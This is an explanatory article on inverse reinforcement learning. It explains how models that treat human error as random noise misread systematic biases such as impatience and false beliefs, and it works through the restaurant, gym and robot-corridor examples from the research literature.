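# Systematic human biases mistaken for random noise in inverse reinforcement learning

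## How inverse reinforcement learning treats human error

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what a person wants from what the person does. They produce a reward function, which assigns a number to how good each state, action or outcome is for the person. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function, and an algorithm finds by trial and error the behaviour that collects the most reward. This works well for chess, where a win can count as 1 and a loss as −1, but much less well for cleaning a table or choosing a pleasant drive to work, because nobody has a formula for how good the results are. IRL instead learns the reward function from examples of people doing the task.

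*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presented early algorithms for the case where the observed behaviour is optimal. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a Google Maps project as the largest published application they know of. Its engineers estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

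When IRL is used only to make a machine copy a skill, a wrong reward function does no harm as long as the copied behaviour is good. The other main use, as Skalse and Abate (2022) point out in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is to learn a person's real preferences. This requires the right reward function, and finding it depends heavily on how the method accounts for the person's mistakes. IRL methods usually assume that mistakes are random, but many human mistakes are systematic. People put off work they care about, for example, or misjudge how a machine will respond, and they err in the same direction each time. An IRL algorithm that treats such errors as noise can infer the wrong goal, sometimes the opposite of the true one.

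### Markov decision processes and the inverse problem

IRL describes the person's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts. The *states* are the situations the person can be in, and the *actions* are what the person can do there. The *transition probabilities* give the chance that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. "Markov" means these chances depend only on the present state and action. The *reward function* R assigns a number to each step. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t.

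*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), for example, modelled the roads around Pittsburgh as a Markov decision process with over 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and 900,000 actions, one for each way of passing from segment to segment at an intersection. The driver received a negative reward for each segment, representing time, stress, fuel and so on, until the trip ended at its destination.

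A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each state. To compare actions one needs their value, which researchers write as Q(s, a): the total discounted reward that a person can expect from taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′),

where T is the transition probability, the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum over the actions a′ available there. In words, the value of an action is its reward now plus the discounted value of the best follow-up, averaged over where the action might lead. With γ = 0.9, an action that pays nothing now but leads for certain to a reward of 10 three steps later has a value of 10 × 0.9³, about 7.3. It beats an action that pays 5 at once and nothing afterwards.

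Reinforcement learning goes from the reward to the behaviour. The inverse problem is to find a reward that makes the observed behaviour likely. In the Bayesian version, the learner starts with a prior probability for each candidate reward function and multiplies it by the probability of every observed action under that candidate:

P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

More than one reward function can usually explain the same behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues note that a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), by Ramachandran and Amir, gives a less trivial example, in which an expert keeps choosing an action that leads by chance to one of three states. A high reward in any one of them would explain the choice. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) therefore calls inverse reinforcement learning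 inherently ill-posed.

The prior can resolve some of this ambiguity. But the formula also includes P(a | s, R), the probability that a person with reward function R takes action a in state s. To calculate it, the learner has to assume a *planner*, a rule that turns the person's reward function into behaviour.

### The noisily rational model

The simplest planner always takes the best action. Under that assumption a single slip ruins the inference. A driver who misses her exit once has done something that has probability zero under her true preferences, so the learner must discard those preferences and look for a reward function under which missing the exit was right. The common remedy is the noisily rational model, also known as the Boltzmann-rational or softmax model:

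P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a)).

The probability of an action rises exponentially with its true expected value. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. For a choice between two actions A and B the formula reduces to

ln [P(A) / P(B)] = β [Q(A) − Q(B)].

If A's reward is 1 higher than the alternative's, a person with β = 0 chooses A half the time. The share rises to 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3, and it approaches 100% as β grows without limit. Behaviour depends only on the product of β and the rewards, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves it unchanged. Choices alone therefore cannot determine both β and the scale of the rewards, and the learner has to fix one of them.

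Ramachandran and Amir based Bayesian IRL on this formula. They assumed that the expert tries to maximise total reward and follows a rule that stays the same over time, and reasoned that the expert is more likely to choose actions with higher Q-values. They justified the exponential form only on the grounds that it fits these assumptions and is easy to reason with. With their method, the expert no longer had to be infallible, the learner no longer needed a complete policy as input, and the output was a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single guess.

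Maximum-entropy IRL derives a similar formula in a different way. Ziebart and colleagues described each route by 22 counts, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of left turns, and took the reward to be a weighted sum of them. They required the model's average counts to match those of real drivers. Many probability distributions over routes meet that requirement, so they chose the one with the greatest entropy, which adds no preference among routes beyond what the matching requires. Under that distribution, the probability of a route is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The formula has no separate β because the weights absorb it. The data came from 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that predicted the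 fastest route.

The noisily rational model became the default partly because it worked and partly because the same formula kept turning up. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) recounts that several research groups with different motives converged on it at about the same time. Rawat and Rust explain that economists had their own version, in which people choose optimally but act partly on circumstances the observer cannot see. Under a standard assumption about those hidden influences, the choices follow the same exponential rule. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) also justifies the rule by limited effort. If all we know is that a person settles for a good-enough result, the distribution of choices with the greatest entropy is the noisily rational one, with β falling as the person tolerates a larger shortfall.

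The maximum-entropy derivation of the noisily rational model is useful because it adds no further assumption about the person, but it therefore ignores any evidence that people err in a particular direction. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), most IRL algorithms still assume that people choose perfectly, follow the noisily rational model, or follow a close variant that also rewards them for keeping their actions random.

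### Noise and systematic bias

In the noisily rational model, exp(βQ) rises with Q whenever β is above 0, so a worse action is never more likely than a better one. Errors that fit this ordering are noise. A *systematic bias* is a repeatable deviation from the best action in a predictable direction. A biased person may pick the worse action most of the time, which the model cannot reproduce with any positive β.

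Skalse and Abate proved when a learner that uses the noisily rational model and has unlimited data can recover the right optimal policies. The reward function it infers is guaranteed to have the same optimal policies as the true one if and only if, in every state, the actions the person takes most often are exactly the optimal ones. The exact distribution of the errors does not otherwise matter. Someone who takes the best action 60% of the time and spreads the other 40% evenly over the alternatives violates the model's exponential formula, but the learner still finds the right optimal policy. Recovering the full ranking of policies, however, requires the person to be noisily rational, although the learner may have the wrong β.

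In maximum-entropy IRL, the test applies to whole routes rather than single turns. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, two of which share their first turn. Their model gives each route a probability of one-third, so the shared turn has a probability of two-thirds. That turn would remain more likely even if the two routes that use it were slightly worse than the third. Better routes are still more likely under the model, but the more likely turn can be the one that leads to worse routes. This difference disappears in a one-off choice between two options, where the effect of a bias is easiest to see.

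### A choice between two options

Suppose option A is truly worth 1 more to someone than option B. If they were noisily rational with β = 1, they would choose A 73% of the time. Because of a bias, they instead choose B 80% of the time.

A learner with β fixed at 1 sees A in 20% of the choices and solves for the difference in value:

Q(A) − Q(B) = ln(0.2 / 0.8) ≈ −1.39.

The true difference is +1, so the learner has reversed the preference, and a machine acting on the result would give B to the person. Fixing β at another positive value changes the size of the inferred difference but not its sign. At β = 5, the difference shrinks to −0.28.

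Suppose instead that the rewards are known and the learner fits β. Since A is better, any β above 0 predicts that the person will choose A more than half the time, and the prediction gets worse as β rises. The best available fit is therefore β = 0, which treats the person's choices as random even though they are quite predictable. If the learner then uses β = 0 for a new choice with unknown rewards, every reward function explains the behaviour equally well, so the learner can infer nothing about the rewards.

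More data reduces the effect of random noise but removes neither error. A noisily rational person with β = 1 has about a 3% chance of choosing B at least six times out of ten, and such accidents average out over hundreds of choices. With the biased person, the standard error of the inferred difference falls from roughly 0.25 after 100 independent choices to 0.025 after 10,000, but the estimate converges to −1.39, so the learner becomes more certain of the wrong answer. This happens because the learner has a *misspecified model*, one that does not contain the process by which the person really chooses.

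A weaker bias can lead to bad advice even when the learner ranks the options correctly. If the person chose A 55% of the time, the learner with β = 1 would infer that A is better than B by 0.2, when the true difference is 1. It would then advise against giving up 0.5 units of reward to swap B for A, even though the swap would leave the person better off.

Fitting β can still be useful. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* reports that a noisily rational model with a fitted β can approximate many known systematic biases, and that the fit improves the inferred reward. This is compatible with the example. A low β makes the learner rely less on unreliable choices, which helps if those choices still indicate the right preference on the whole, but it cannot reverse the inference if they indicate the wrong one.

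Both kinds of error can appear in a single run of inference. In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans simulated a learner watching Alice, an imaginary procrastinator who has nine days to do a tedious task and does it on the last. An optimal agent would work on the first day or never. The learner assumed that Alice was optimal apart from an unknown amount of noise, and after six days of waiting it was very confident that she did not care about the task. When she finally did it, the learner's estimate of how much she cared jumped back to roughly where it had started, because it could now explain her behaviour only as very noisy all along. When Steinhardt and Evans allowed for the possibility that Alice overweights the present, the learner never became confident that she did not care.

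### Why good prediction is not enough

A model can predict a person's behaviour very well and still fail to identify what the person values, so accurate prediction does not show that an inferred reward function is correct. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit, and who regrets it.

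Suppose the smoker lights up on 95% of days. With β = 1, one explanation is that smoking is worth 2.94 more to him than abstaining. Another is that abstaining is worth 1 more, but a craving adds 3.94 to the pull of the cigarette at the moment of choice. Both explanations predict the same behavior, so no record of how often he smokes can show which is right. But a machine trying to help him needs to know, because it should offer him a cigarette only if he is better off smoking.

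Behaviour alone cannot in general separate a bias from a preference, even when the data include what a smoker does once an effective treatment becomes available. Steinhardt and Evans describe a smoker, Bob, who would carry on even then, perhaps because he is in denial about his health or is convinced that he would relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking still predicts his choices accurately across many hypothetical situations, so standard IRL would miss his values even with unlimited data of this sort. People who doubt the theory rely on evidence other than his choices, such as what they know about addiction.

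Predictive accuracy can even favour the wrong goal. In another of their examples, a person spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A learner that infers that the person enjoys boring tasks is right on 99 of the 100 days. A learner that infers the right goal but is slightly wrong about how the work leads to it may well score lower. The difference shows only when a short cut appears, because the first learner fails to predict that the person will take it. The taxi results call for the same caution. An overlap of 78.8% is good evidence that the model predicts routes, but a driver who dislikes motorways could take the same routes as one who wrongly believes that motorways are always jammed.

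Most experiments on this problem study three families of bias. The first is impatience. People give too much weight to immediate rewards, or plan only a few steps ahead, and so act against goals they sincerely hold. The second is false beliefs. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student wanted to finish but was wrong about how long the work would take. The third concerns attitudes to risk and loss. People may refuse a gamble that is good on average or, as prospect theory holds, weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain.

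## Temptation and false beliefs in the restaurant experiment

One way to stop a learner from mistaking a bias for a preference is to build the bias into its model of the person. Evans and colleagues tried this on a problem small enough to solve exactly. A person walks through a few streets to get lunch, and the learner sees only the route. The neighbourhood has a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain, D1 close to the starting point and D2 beside the shortest route to the cafe. The learner must infer which food the person likes, given that she may be impatient or wrong about which shops are open.

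### Why preferences reverse as a reward comes near

With a fixed discount factor γ, an extra day's wait costs the same proportion of a reward whether it begins today or a month from now. Hyperbolic discounting devalues rewards steeply at first and gently later. It multiplies a reward d steps away by

1 / (1 + kd),

where k sets the strength of the discounting. If k = 1 and a step is a day, a reward loses half its value over the first day, but only 3% of what remains between day 30 and day 31.

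Evans and colleagues illustrate the consequence with money. At k = 1, a person takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's payment is worth only $55 to her today. If both payments are 30 days further away, she prefers the $110, which is worth $3.44 to her against $3.23 for the $100. But when the thirtieth day arrives, she takes the $100. Exponential discounting, which uses a fixed γ, is the only kind that never produces such a reversal, as Skalse and Abate (2024) recall in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. People do reverse their preferences in experiments, which is an important reason researchers think the hyperbolic curve fits them better.

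The same thing can happen to someone walking to lunch. Suppose k = 1, the walker values a donut at 20 and a vegetarian meal at 30, and the meal is always two steps further away than the donut.

| Steps to donut and meal | Value of donut now | Value of meal now |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 6 | 20/5 = 4.0 | 30/7 ≈ 4.3 |
| 3 and 5 | 20/4 = 5.0 | 30/6 = 5.0 |
| 1 and 3 | 20/2 = 10.0 | 30/4 = 7.5 |

She sets out for the meal, becomes indifferent between the meal and the donut three steps from the donut shop, and then stops for the donut. An exponential discounter would compare 20 with 30γ² at every point of the walk, so her preference would stay the same throughout.

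### Naive and Sophisticated agents

The discount curve alone does not determine the route, which also depends on what the walker expects of herself. A Naive agent assumes that she will later weigh her options as she does now. A Sophisticated agent knows that her preferences will change and plans around it. Evans and colleagues took this distinction from economics and wrote both agents as a single recursion. If d is the delay between the moment of planning and the action in question, the value of action a in state s is

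V(s, a, d) = R(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[V(s′, a′, d + 1)],

where E is the average over the next states s′ and over the next actions a′ that she expects to take. She chooses by the noisily rational rule with V in place of Q. For the action she takes right now, d is 0.

The two agents differ only in how they predict a′. The Naive agent predicts it with a delay of d + 1, as if her future self would keep measuring delays from today. The Sophisticated agent predicts it with a delay of 0, as if her future self would measure delays afresh. Both agents do measure delays afresh at each step, so only the Sophisticated agent predicts her own behaviour correctly.

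Four steps from the donut shop, the Naive walker values the donut at 4.0 and the meal at 4.3, so she expects to walk past the shop. One step away, she values them at 10 and 7.5, and she goes in. The Sophisticated walker foresees this reversal, so she knows at the start that the direct route ends in a donut. She therefore chooses between the donut, worth 4.0 to her now, and the meal by a route that avoids the shop. If that route takes eight steps, the meal is worth 30/9, or 3.3, and she chooses the donut. If the meal's undiscounted value were 38 instead of 30, it would be worth 4.2 to her by the long route, and she would take the detour.

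Both patterns occur only when the rewards lie in a certain range. With these distances and a donut worth 20, the Naive walker sets out for the meal and then gives in only if the meal is worth between 28 and 40. The Sophisticated walker takes the detour only if the meal is worth between 36 and 40. Above 40, both walkers prefer the meal even at the door of the donut shop, so neither needs a detour.

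On Evans and colleagues' map, the Naive walker takes the shortest route toward the cafe but stops at D2. The Sophisticated walker has similar tastes but reaches the cafe by a longer route past the noodle shop.

### What a noise-only learner infers from the walk

The Naive walk is a mistake whichever food she prefers. If she wanted a donut, D1 sold the same ones nearby, and if she wanted the meal, she should have kept going. A learner that models all errors as random therefore cannot explain the walk well.

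The walk can be simplified to two choices between a donut and the meal. She first chooses the meal over a donut, then a donut over the meal. In an undiscounted noisily rational model, the difference in value is the same both times, so the probability p of choosing the meal is too. The whole walk then has probability p(1 − p), which peaks at 25% when p is one half. The learner can reach 25% only by inferring that she values the two foods equally or that β is close to 0. In fact, she values the meal 50% more than the donut. A Naive model with the values from the table and β = 10 gives the same two choices a probability of about 95%.

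If the learner observed only her daily choices at the second shop, it would infer from how often she chose donuts that she prefers them. This is the same reversed preference as in the two-option example, and here temptation causes it.

Evans and colleagues ran their own learner on the Naive walk, and it also found two explanations. Either the walker was very noisy, or she was Naive and preferred the cafe to the donut shop, but not strongly enough to resist temptation.

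Their slides for a talk on the study include a procrastinator who promises a friend comments on a draft paper and then does nothing for seven days. A learner that assumes optimal planning infers a lot of noise and a low value for the task, as with Steinhardt and Evans's procrastinator. A learner that allows for Naive discounting infers a somewhat higher value, because impatience can explain part of the delay. Its estimate is still low, as it should be, because the only evidence is a week of inaction.

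Zatezalo (2023), in the bachelor's thesis *Investigating Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Human Behavior*, applied maximum-entropy IRL to routes from simulated Naive and Sophisticated agents on a six-by-six grid, then compared those routes with the routes of an unbiased agent that followed the recovered rewards. With weak discounting (k = 0.02), the routes matched at 39% of points for the Naive agent and 42.6% for the Sophisticated one. With stronger discounting, the match fell as low as 24.7% and 30.6%, respectively. The direction of this result agrees with the argument above, but the evidence is weak because the measure counts points up to 2.3 squares apart as matching and, as Zatezalo warns, the agents may not reproduce the two types faithfully.

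### Inferring goals, beliefs and biases together

Evans and colleagues had their learner infer the walker's bias as well as her preferences, which meant inferring five things at once: the reward of each restaurant, the walker's beliefs about which shops were open, her discount strength k, her noise level β, and her type, which could be Naive, Sophisticated or free of discounting. The learner worked as in Bayesian IRL, but with a prior over combinations of all five instead of over reward functions alone.

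The prior was uniform over a bounded range for each component. The program divided these ranges into a coarse grid and computed the probability of every combination exactly. Each restaurant had two rewards, one on arrival and one a step later, so the model could represent food that is especially tempting at close range.

The inferred components depend on each other, so the learner cannot infer the walker's reward without also inferring something about her impatience. For the Sophisticated detour, a low value for the vegetarian meal fits badly at any k, because she would have gone straight to a donut shop. A very high value fits badly unless k is also high, because otherwise she could have taken the direct route without risk of stopping.

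A false belief could also explain the walker's route. Suppose the noodle shop on the long route is closed, and she may not know this. She might have wanted noodles, found the shop closed and gone on to the cafe. In the model, she starts with a probability that the shop is open and updates it by Bayes' rule when she sees the shop. If she was confident that it was open, her route is most plausible when she values noodles highly. If she thought it was closed, her taste for noodles doesn't affect her route, so the route is no evidence about how much she likes them.

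A learner that assumes the walker knows which restaurants are open would miss this explanation and have to attribute the detour to temptation or noise. The same method cannot correct for every false belief, though. The walker is wrong about the state of the world but knows where each step will take her. A learner would need a different model for people who misjudge the effects of their own actions.

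### Two donuts and one vegetarian meal

In one example, the learner watches the same walker on three occasions, with slightly different maps. She eats at a donut shop twice and at the cafe once, taking a longer route to the cafe. A learner that doesn't model time inconsistency infers that she prefers donuts. It has to treat the trip to the cafe as noise, which makes its predictions of her future choices vague.

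The full model gives a probability of 0.59, with a 95% interval of ±0.05, that she prefers the cafe. The main evidence is the detour, because someone who prefers donuts has no reason to walk further to avoid them, whereas a Sophisticated walker who prefers the cafe does. Her two donut choices are weaker evidence of her preference, because such a walker may go straight to a donut shop when no route avoids the temptation.

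A probability of 0.59 is odds of about 1.4 to 1, which makes the conclusion only slightly more likely than not. The probability rises as Evans and colleagues lower the prior probability of a very noisy walker, so the strength of the conclusion depends partly on a choice the modeller makes before seeing any data. The result is still an improvement for a machine that must act on it. The noise-only learner would start bringing her donuts, while a learner at 0.59 has good reason to look for more evidence first.

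### Comparison with human judges

The walkers were invented, so they had no true preferences to check the model's inferences against. Evans and colleagues instead compared those inferences with people's, assuming that people are good at judging each other's preferences in simple, familiar situations.

In the first experiment, 120 people in two groups learned that the walker knew the neighbourhood and saw two earlier trips that suggested she liked the cafe. One group then scored four explanations of the Naive walk from 1 to 3, and the other did the same for the Sophisticated detour. The explanations came from a pilot in which people had written their own. Those for the Naive walk were that the donuts had tempted her, that she wanted variety, that she preferred donuts, and that the cafe was too far. Those for the detour were that she was avoiding temptation, that she wanted variety, that she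 liked a long walk, and that she wanted to try the noodles. Temptation had the highest average score for the Naive walk, as did avoiding temptation for the detour. This supports the idea that people think in terms of temptation, but participants had already learned what she liked from the earlier trips, whereas IRL has to infer it.

Unlike in the first experiment, people in the second saw no earlier trips and did not know whether the walker was well informed. Thirty-one saw the Naive walk, where one donut branch might now be better than the other, and 40 saw the detour with the noodle shop closed. They wrote their own explanations, which the researchers sorted into temptation, false belief, preference and other. One person suggested that the walker had not known about the nearer donut shop. For the model, the researchers calculated how likely the observed route was under each type of explanation.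 One such explanation was that the walker was more than 85% sure the noodle shop was open.

People and the model agreed on the three highest-scoring categories for both routes, but this is a weak test because there were only four categories, one of them a catch-all. The ranking of false beliefs and preferences above temptation is more informative. The reward ranges worked out above show why the model should favour those two explanations. Even a Naive or Sophisticated walker takes these routes only if her rewards fall within narrow limits, whereas a person who believes that the noodle shop is open only has to like noodles.

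In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three trips with two donuts and one vegetarian meal. Evans and colleagues report that 54% inferred a preference for the cafe, with a 95% interval of ±7 points, and describe this as a majority in line with the model's 59%. But the interval includes 50%, so the data do not establish a majority. The interval also looks too narrow. If each person gave one yes-or-no answer, 7 points is about one standard error, and the 95% interval would be roughly ±14. The two percentages also measure different things, since the 54% is the share of people who chose an answer and the 59% is a single learner's degree of belief.

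The experiment counts against the simple rule that people prefer whatever they choose most often. If everyone followed that rule, nearly all of the 50 participants would have said donuts, but about half did not.

Evans and colleagues called the study a first step and asked for more realistic settings and a standard of comparison other than human guesses. The learner considered only biases they had programmed by hand. It also enumerated every combination of parameters, so another unknown with ten possible values would multiply the computation by ten. Later methods can handle richer tasks and real people. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) fitted a planner with varying foresight to people playing road-crossing and driving games. The planner represents how far ahead people look, but not hyperbolic discounting.

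### Uncertainty about the discounting itself

A learner that assumes hyperbolic discounting can still have a misspecified model, because other processes also make people give in to temptation. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) explains choice reversals by discounting that varies at random. Economists often explain them by quasi-hyperbolic discounting, in which every future reward is discounted by the same extra factor relative to the present. *Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting* (2025) attributes reversals to attention and memory. In its simulations, a person who carries the weights from her last plan into the next decision tends to consume more than she intended. If the weights stay constant, she keeps much closer to her plan.

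The learner must assume the right type of agent as well as the right discount curve. Skalse and Abate give an example with a gym, where k = 1. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising a step later has a reward of −16, and the benefit a step after that is worth 30. From home, joining and exercising are together worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which beats staying away at 0. At the gym, however, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. The Naive person joins but goes home without exercising. The Sophisticated person foresees this and never joins. Skalse and Abate add a *resolute* person, who keeps to the preferences she had at the start and therefore joins and exercises.

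All three types have the same reward function and discount curve. A learner that assumed exponential discounting would see the Naive person pay for a membership and get nothing from it, and could explain this only by inferring that she enjoys paying for memberships or by treating her choice as noise. Skalse and Abate define a noisily rational version of each type but leave open which one fits people best.

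One could instead measure the discount curve separately, in a task where the rewards are known. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022) developed such a method in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*. When a person switches from one action to another, both should be worth the same to her at that moment, so the method selects the curve that makes their values at the switching times as equal as possible. In simulated investment and movement tasks, the best-fitting curve was close to the one that had generated the data, even though they had added noise to the switching times. They used no human data, and they assumed that the person otherwise chose optimally.

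Their account also casts doubt on whether hyperbolic discounting is always a bias. Suppose a promised reward comes from a source that is equally likely to be perfectly reliable or to have a 50% chance of failing each day. The chance that the reward is still available is 75% after one day, 62.5% after two, and practically 50% after both 30 and 31 days. An extra day's wait therefore reduces the reward's expected value sharply at first and barely at all later, much as in hyperbolic discounting. If beliefs about the daily risk follow a particular distribution, the discount curve is exactly hyperbolic.

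However, this reasoning justifies a different kind of reversal from the one in the restaurant study. The simulated investor spends money at first and starts to save later, because the longer nothing goes wrong, the safer it seems to wait. She becomes more patient because she keeps to her original discount curve, as a resolute person would, whereas the walker restarts the curve at every step and becomes less patient as the donut gets closer. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) likewise treats hyperbolic discounting as an objective to pursue consistently, and reports that its time-consistent method outperformed an earlier one whose behaviour ignored the passage of time. A time-consistent planner is useful for building artificial agents, but a learner that used one to interpret a Naive person would misinterpret her.

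### What remains ambiguous when the bias is known

Skalse and Abate proved that even a learner with unlimited data that knows the person's discount curve, type and β can fail to find out what she would do without the bias. Her behaviour, whether Naive or Sophisticated, shows the learner only how much better one action looks to her than another in each state under her biased planning, and many reward functions produce the same comparisons.

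A small example shows the difficulty. A person with k = 1 can choose B, which pays 4 today, or A, which pays something today and something tomorrow. Here are two candidate reward functions:

| Candidate | A today | A tomorrow | A's value to her now | A's value at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 + 10/2 = 5 | 0 + 9 = 9 |
| 2 | 10 | −10 | 10 − 10/2 = 5 | 10 − 9 = 1 |

Both candidates make A worth 5 to her at the moment of choice, so they predict the same behaviour at every β. But for someone who discounts exponentially at γ = 0.9, A is better than B under candidate 1 and worse under candidate 2. These choices therefore don't show whether a machine designed to help her act without the bias should encourage A or discourage it.

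Skalse and Abate generalise this case to every environment that is certain to end within a fixed number of steps and in which the person's actions have some influence over where she ends up. Unless her discount over the first step equals γ, every reward function has an alternative that produces exactly the same behaviour but a different optimal policy under exponential discounting. The restriction to environments that end is partly technical, since the sum of hyperbolically discounted rewards can otherwise be infinite. They left for later work the question of what happens when the learner also assumes the wrong discount function.

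The theorem allows any reward for any step, and a learner that can rule out some rewards may do better. In the example, the learner could watch the person choose a day in advance. With every reward a day further off, B is worth 4/2 = 2 to her. Under candidate 1, A is worth 10/3, about 3.3, and she commits herself to A. Under candidate 2, A is worth 10/2 − 10/3, about 1.7, and she commits herself to B. This works only if the learner may assume that the rewards are the same in both situations and that the day of waiting adds none.

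Evans and colleagues relied on a similar assumption. They placed the rewards at the restaurants and, except in their second experiment, gave both donut branches the same value. Without such restrictions, the learner could have explained the detour as a preference for that street.

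## Wrong beliefs about how a machine responds: the Lunar Lander study

The walker in the restaurant experiment always knew where a step would take her, but people who steer machines often don't know what their actions will do. A driver on ice may turn the wheel as she would on a dry road, and a beginner may expect a drone to stop the moment he lets go of the stick. A person's *internal dynamics* are their beliefs about what their actions will do. These beliefs can differ from the real dynamics, the actual effects of the actions, which the transition probabilities of the Markov decision process describe.

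Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) proposed in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* that many apparent mistakes would be nearly optimal if the world worked the way the person believes it does. If a learner can work out what the person believes, it can infer the goal behind the mistakes.

### A corridor with swapped keys

Suppose a user steers a robot along a corridor of nine cells, numbered from left to right. The robot starts in cell 5, and she wants to move it to cell 9. The left key moves it one cell left and the right key moves it one cell right, but she believes the opposite. So she presses the left key four times, and the robot ends up in cell 1.

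In a simplified version, a step towards the goal earns a reward of 1, a step away earns −1, and the user looks only one step ahead. With β = 1, she presses the key she thinks is correct 88% of the time. Standard IRL assumes that she knows what the keys do, so it treats each press of the left key as e², or 7.4, times as likely if her goal is cell 1 as if it is cell 9. After four presses, the odds are almost 3,000 to 1 in favour of cell 1, and the learner places the goal at the wrong end of the corridor.

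A learner that knew about her false belief would reach the same odds in favour of cell 9. But a learner that is unsure about both the goal and the belief cannot distinguish "she wants cell 1 and knows the keys" from "she wants cell 9 and has the keys swapped", however many presses it sees, because both predict every press equally well. If it starts with a 5% probability that she has the keys swapped and no preference between the two ends, its probability for cell 1 approaches 95% as it sees more presses.

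Watching her do a task with a known goal resolves the ambiguity. If someone asks her to take the robot to cell 1 and she presses "right", she must have the two keys mixed up. Reddy and colleagues built their method on this idea. They learned a user's beliefs from tasks with known goals, then used those beliefs to interpret her behaviour when the goal was unknown.

A real user would soon notice that the robot was going the wrong way, but the method assumes that her internal dynamics stay the same while the learner collects data. Reddy and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for someone who has practised with a remote-controlled robot but still finds it hard to control.

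### Learning beliefs from known goals

To learn how a machine moves, an engineer would normally record the state, the action and the next state. These records do not reveal the user's internal dynamics, because the next state shows what the machine did, not what she expected it to do. Her expectations can be inferred only from the actions she chose. Reddy and colleagues call their method for doing this *inverse soft Q-learning*.

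The user first performs several training tasks whose reward functions the learner knows. The learner assumes that she follows the noisily rational rule with β = 1. Her beliefs enter through the soft Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)], where V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s, a).

Here T is the dynamics she believes in, which may differ from the real ones. The other change from the ordinary Bellman equation is that V is a "soft" maximum over the values of the next actions, instead of the value of the best one. For two actions worth 3 and 1, the maximum is 3 and the soft maximum is 3.13. The soft maximum is slightly higher because this version of the noisily rational user also gains something from keeping her actions random.

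The equation connects her beliefs to her actions. If the known goal is cell 9 and she believes the left key moves the robot right, the left key has the higher Q-value, and the model gives each press of that key a probability of 88%. If her beliefs matched the real dynamics, each press would have a probability of 12%.

The learner then searches for the T and Q-values that make her observed actions most likely, requiring the equation to hold for every state and action. Each task has its own Q-values because the rewards differ, but all tasks share the same T. Without the equation, the learner could pick any Q-values that fit her actions and would learn nothing about T.

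Since this requirement is hard to enforce exactly, Reddy and colleagues turned it into a penalty. They minimised

−Σ ln P(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ δ(s, a)²,

where δ is the difference between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation. The first sum covers the observed actions, and the second covers all states and actions in every task. The constant ρ sets the cost of violating the equation. When positions and speeds vary continuously, the second sum would have infinitely many terms, so they computed it for a sample of states and actions from random play. They also assumed in such cases that the user expects one definite result from each action.

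### Why one training task is not enough

Suppose the only training task is to reach cell 9, and the user presses the left key. She may believe this key moves the robot one cell right, but her choice makes just as much sense if she believes it takes the robot straight to cell 9 from anywhere in the corridor. With a single task, the learner can always explain the user's actions by assuming she believes they reach the goal at once.

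One remedy is to use several tasks, because the same beliefs must explain her behaviour in all of them. When the goal is cell 1, she presses the right key, so she cannot believe that every key leads to cell 9. She might still believe that the left key jumps to cell 9 and the right key to cell 1. A third task, moving the robot from cell 8 to cell 7, rules this out. She presses the right key, but if she believed in the jumps, she would prefer the left key, because she would expect it to leave the robot two cells from the target instead of six.

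The other remedy is the *action-intent prior*, which assumes that whatever the user expects from an action is something that one of the available actions really does:

T(s′ | s, a) = Σ T_real(s′ | s, b) f(b | s, a).

The sum runs over the actions b, and f is the probability that a user who chooses a intends the real effect of b. The learner estimates f instead of T. In cell 5, the user can only expect the robot to reach cell 4 or cell 6, so the learner cannot infer that the user expects a jump to a distant cell. This works for a user who mixes up the controls, but not for a driver who thinks her car can stop instantly on ice, since no action has that effect.

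Reddy and colleagues tested both remedies on simulated users in a seven-by-seven grid. The users had four movement keys, and any square could be the target. One user mixed up the keys in the same way everywhere, while the other's confusion could vary from square to square. The learner received 1,000 demonstrations for each training task, and its estimate of the internal dynamics became more accurate with more tasks. The action-intent prior helped when the confusion was the same everywhere but had mixed effects when it could vary.

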